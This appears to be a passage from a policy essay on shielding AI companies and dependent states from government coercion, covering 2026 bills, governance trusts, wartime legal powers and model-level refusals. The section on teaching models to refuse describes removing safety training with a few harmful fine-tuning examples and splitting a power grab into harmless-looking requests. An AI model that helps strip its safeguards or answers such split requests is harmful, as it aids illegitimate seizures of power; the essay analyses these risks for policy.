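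The draft bill would probably not have prevented the June order against Fable 5. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The commerce secretary could therefore send Anthropic another letter like the one in June without going to court. To prevent that, Congress would have to amend export control law too.

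Critics also accuse Anthropic of writing rules that suit itself. David Sacks made that charge about Amodei's later proposals, arguing that strict rules would burden small labs. Critics of the October draft instead say its rules are too weak to trouble a large lab. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the labs would pay them. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could not set stricter standards for them later. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part about state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

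### More power for regulators

On November 30 Dario Amodei asked for much more government power than the October draft would have granted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed five elements for a law, including evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access. The law would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would decide how capable a model could become before its developer had to improve its safeguards. Amodei suggested CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, but proposed no figures for these limits.

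These powers may be necessary for safety, but they would also be useful to a president who wanted control. An agency that sets its own thresholds can set them where they hurt one company, and CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary the president can fire. The embedded evaluators would know about a new model's military uses months before the public did. Congress could reduce the danger by writing the thresholds into the law, or by forbidding evaluators to share what they learn for any purpose except safety. Amodei wanted federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, which would keep some authority from the president.

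Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's memo of the same day was mainly about the technology. They argued that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence "may also be beyond our control", The Business Times reported. The capability limits they proposed would also restrain a government, but only if those limits covered its secret projects, where violations would be hardest for outsiders to detect.

Some members of Congress thought none of this was enough. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by promoting a bill he had written with Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats will be able to bring such bills to a vote from January, but Stanton expects a cool response from the White House (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A law that restrains the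 president is especially hard to pass because he can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that six technology executives signed with Trump on September 29 requires much less of everyone. Amodei praised its support for embedded evaluators, but he also argued that voluntary rules are inadequate because a single company that breaks them could endanger the public. The accord is even weaker as a limit on the state, because the government keeps all its powers and a company that signed can still receive an export order or a call from the president.

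Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Congress did not create the force, so a president can change its instructions or close it without a vote. Clayton also answers to Trump in his other job. He can coordinate agencies that might otherwise give AI companies conflicting orders, but he is unlikely to protect a company from the president.

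The government's framework for examining models before release has a similar weakness. Officials have kept it confidential, and a company cannot hold officials to rules that nobody outside the process has read. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework.

### Would a statute hold in a war?

Legal rules have sometimes limited state control of companies. The Supreme Court made Truman return the steel mills he had seized, even though American troops were fighting in Korea. Trump's peacetime attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 is a closer parallel. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because Congress had exempted the exchange of "informational materials"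 from the law. If a president used the same law to cut off an AI company's foreign customers, the company might claim that exemption for its models' answers, though no court has ruled on the question.

Wartime presidents also have powers that Anthropic's draft would leave unchanged. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a state or threat of war can close or take over facilities for "wire communication" and pay compensation later. A court would have to decide whether that covers a data center. And Congress can grant new powers quickly. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it passed the First War Powers Act, which among other things let the president censor communications with foreign countries.

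A statute is therefore more likely to delay a determined president than to stop him. The steel companies waited nearly two months to get their mills back, and a war over Taiwan might be decided in less time. But a law that requires a written order and a judge's approval gives a company a lawful reason to refuse an informal demand, and gives the president's own lawyers grounds to object.

### Trusts, foundations and shareholders

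Anthropic and OpenAI both let a body with a public purpose choose directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Other shareholders need a very large majority to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares at the time, but special voting rights let it appoint and remove all the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had threatened to challenge earlier plans, accepted this one in return for conditions. One condition is that the directors must consider only OpenAI's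 mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. The structure therefore gives some authority over the company to two state governments that don't take orders from the president.

These arrangements would help most against the kind of pressure Nvidia's directors faced. Investors who panic about a falling share price cannot vote out directors whom the trust or the foundation chose. The directors of a public benefit corporation can also turn down a profitable government contract with less fear of a shareholder lawsuit. But trustees could not check what officials told them about a chief executive any better than Nvidia's board could.

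Anthropic's stock market listing in November makes the company more vulnerable to government pressure but also makes that pressure harder to hide. The company repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to a Bulgarian report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Those investors can now sell within seconds of a hostile presidential post, which makes such a post more damaging to the company. A listed company also has to tell investors about events that seriously affect its business, so a government would find it harder to keep a major demand secret. But securities law lets an agency head, with the president's authority, excuse a company from some accounting requirements when it helps with national security work.

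A trust or foundation doesn't bind the government, which never agreed to it. A valid order under the Defense Production Act applies to the company no matter who chose its directors. The directors could resign in protest, but the order would still stand. They might also want to obey it. Amodei has written that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and trustees who agreed with him could reasonably decide that helping a democracy win a war served their purpose.

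### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers can put limits in the model itself. They write down how it should behave, train it on examples and graded answers that follow those rules, and test the result. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" for Claude. Its short list of things the model must never do includes helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. The document compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have always needed, and asks it to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, ruled out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

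If the training worked, it would restore some of the protection that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect countries to lose when AI replaces people who might disobey. But the model would have to recognize a seizure of power. Anthropic's tests of legitimacy include whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether they remain accountable to courts and the press, and whether they are acting openly. War makes all three harder to judge. Ukraine has not held its scheduled presidential election since Russia's invasion because its law forbids elections under martial law, but a leader elsewhere might invent an emergency to avoid losing an election. Plotters could also divide the work into requests that look harmless, such as a duty roster for one barracks and a traffic plan for another.

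Anyone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten harmful training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undo much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That was an old model, and they used OpenAI's own customization service, which the company can monitor, but a government with a copy of the weights would not need the service. Anthropic's constitution applies to the company's generally available Claude models, and Anthropic has said that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

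The D.C. Circuit has treated trained-in restrictions as a supply chain risk, which gives suppliers a reason to leave them out of military models. Congress could fix this by requiring the restrictions, so that officials could not punish a supplier for including them. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests requiring Congress's consent before the government deploys a major AI system. According to saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei proposed in June to restrict the uses directly, with limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and on data brokers.

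A rule against illegitimate seizures of power would do little to protect a foreign hospital from losing access to a model. A president who cuts off another country in a lawful war is not seizing power at home, and the company can block access without involving the model.

### What a dependent state can do

Other states have no vote in Congress and no seat on the trust, so they need protections of their own.

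| Protection | Main cost | Weakness in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several suppliers | Testing each model and training staff to use it | One order could cover every American supplier |
| An American model on local servers | Chips, guards and a company willing to hand over its weights | No updates, and Washington may refuse an export license |
| An open model | Chips and engineers | It may trail the best models and could hide faults |
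| A continuity clause, such as 60 days' notice | A higher price | A government order may excuse the company |
| An access agreement with the US government | Concessions on other matters | A president can withdraw |

In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of respondents said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they decided where to run AI (Birchall, 2026, *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*). Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that full independence would be too expensive and advised Europe to secure control over a few "key leverage points" instead.

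The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move national security data onto its own systems first, while businesses keep using American technology. That order makes sense for intelligence agencies and armed forces, but it could leave hospitals among the last to get a backup. A hospital could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by testing one open model on its own scans and keeping the hardware to run it.

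A data center on European soil offers little protection if an American company operates it. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

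A state that held a copy of an American model on its own servers would be in roughly the same position as Britain with its Trident missiles. Britain leases the missiles from the United States and can fire them without American permission, but it could not maintain them for many years without American help. That degree of independence may be enough for a short war. Getting the copy would be difficult, because a developer that gives its weights to a foreign government creates one more place from which someone could steal them.

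A continuity clause protects a customer mainly against the company. In the earlier example, where a country needs 60 days to switch, 60 days' notice would eliminate its loss if the company honored the clause. No contract could have delayed the June directive, which took effect the same evening. But a clause can help when officials ask for a cut-off without ordering it, because the company can reply that it would have to break a contract and pay damages.

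The EU's June agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos 5 had the same weakness, and the US government overrode it within days. An agreement with the US government itself would protect access better. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls before they lead to a loss of access. It thinks existing export-control bodies are too slow because they decide by consensus. If American officials had to consult the group before restricting a model, European users such as hospitals might get a few weeks' warning.

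Such an agreement would be most reliable between countries that expect to fight on the same side. A state that stayed neutral or opposed the war would need the agreement more but could rely on it less. Such a state would be safer if the United States also needed something from it, such as Dutch chipmaking machines.
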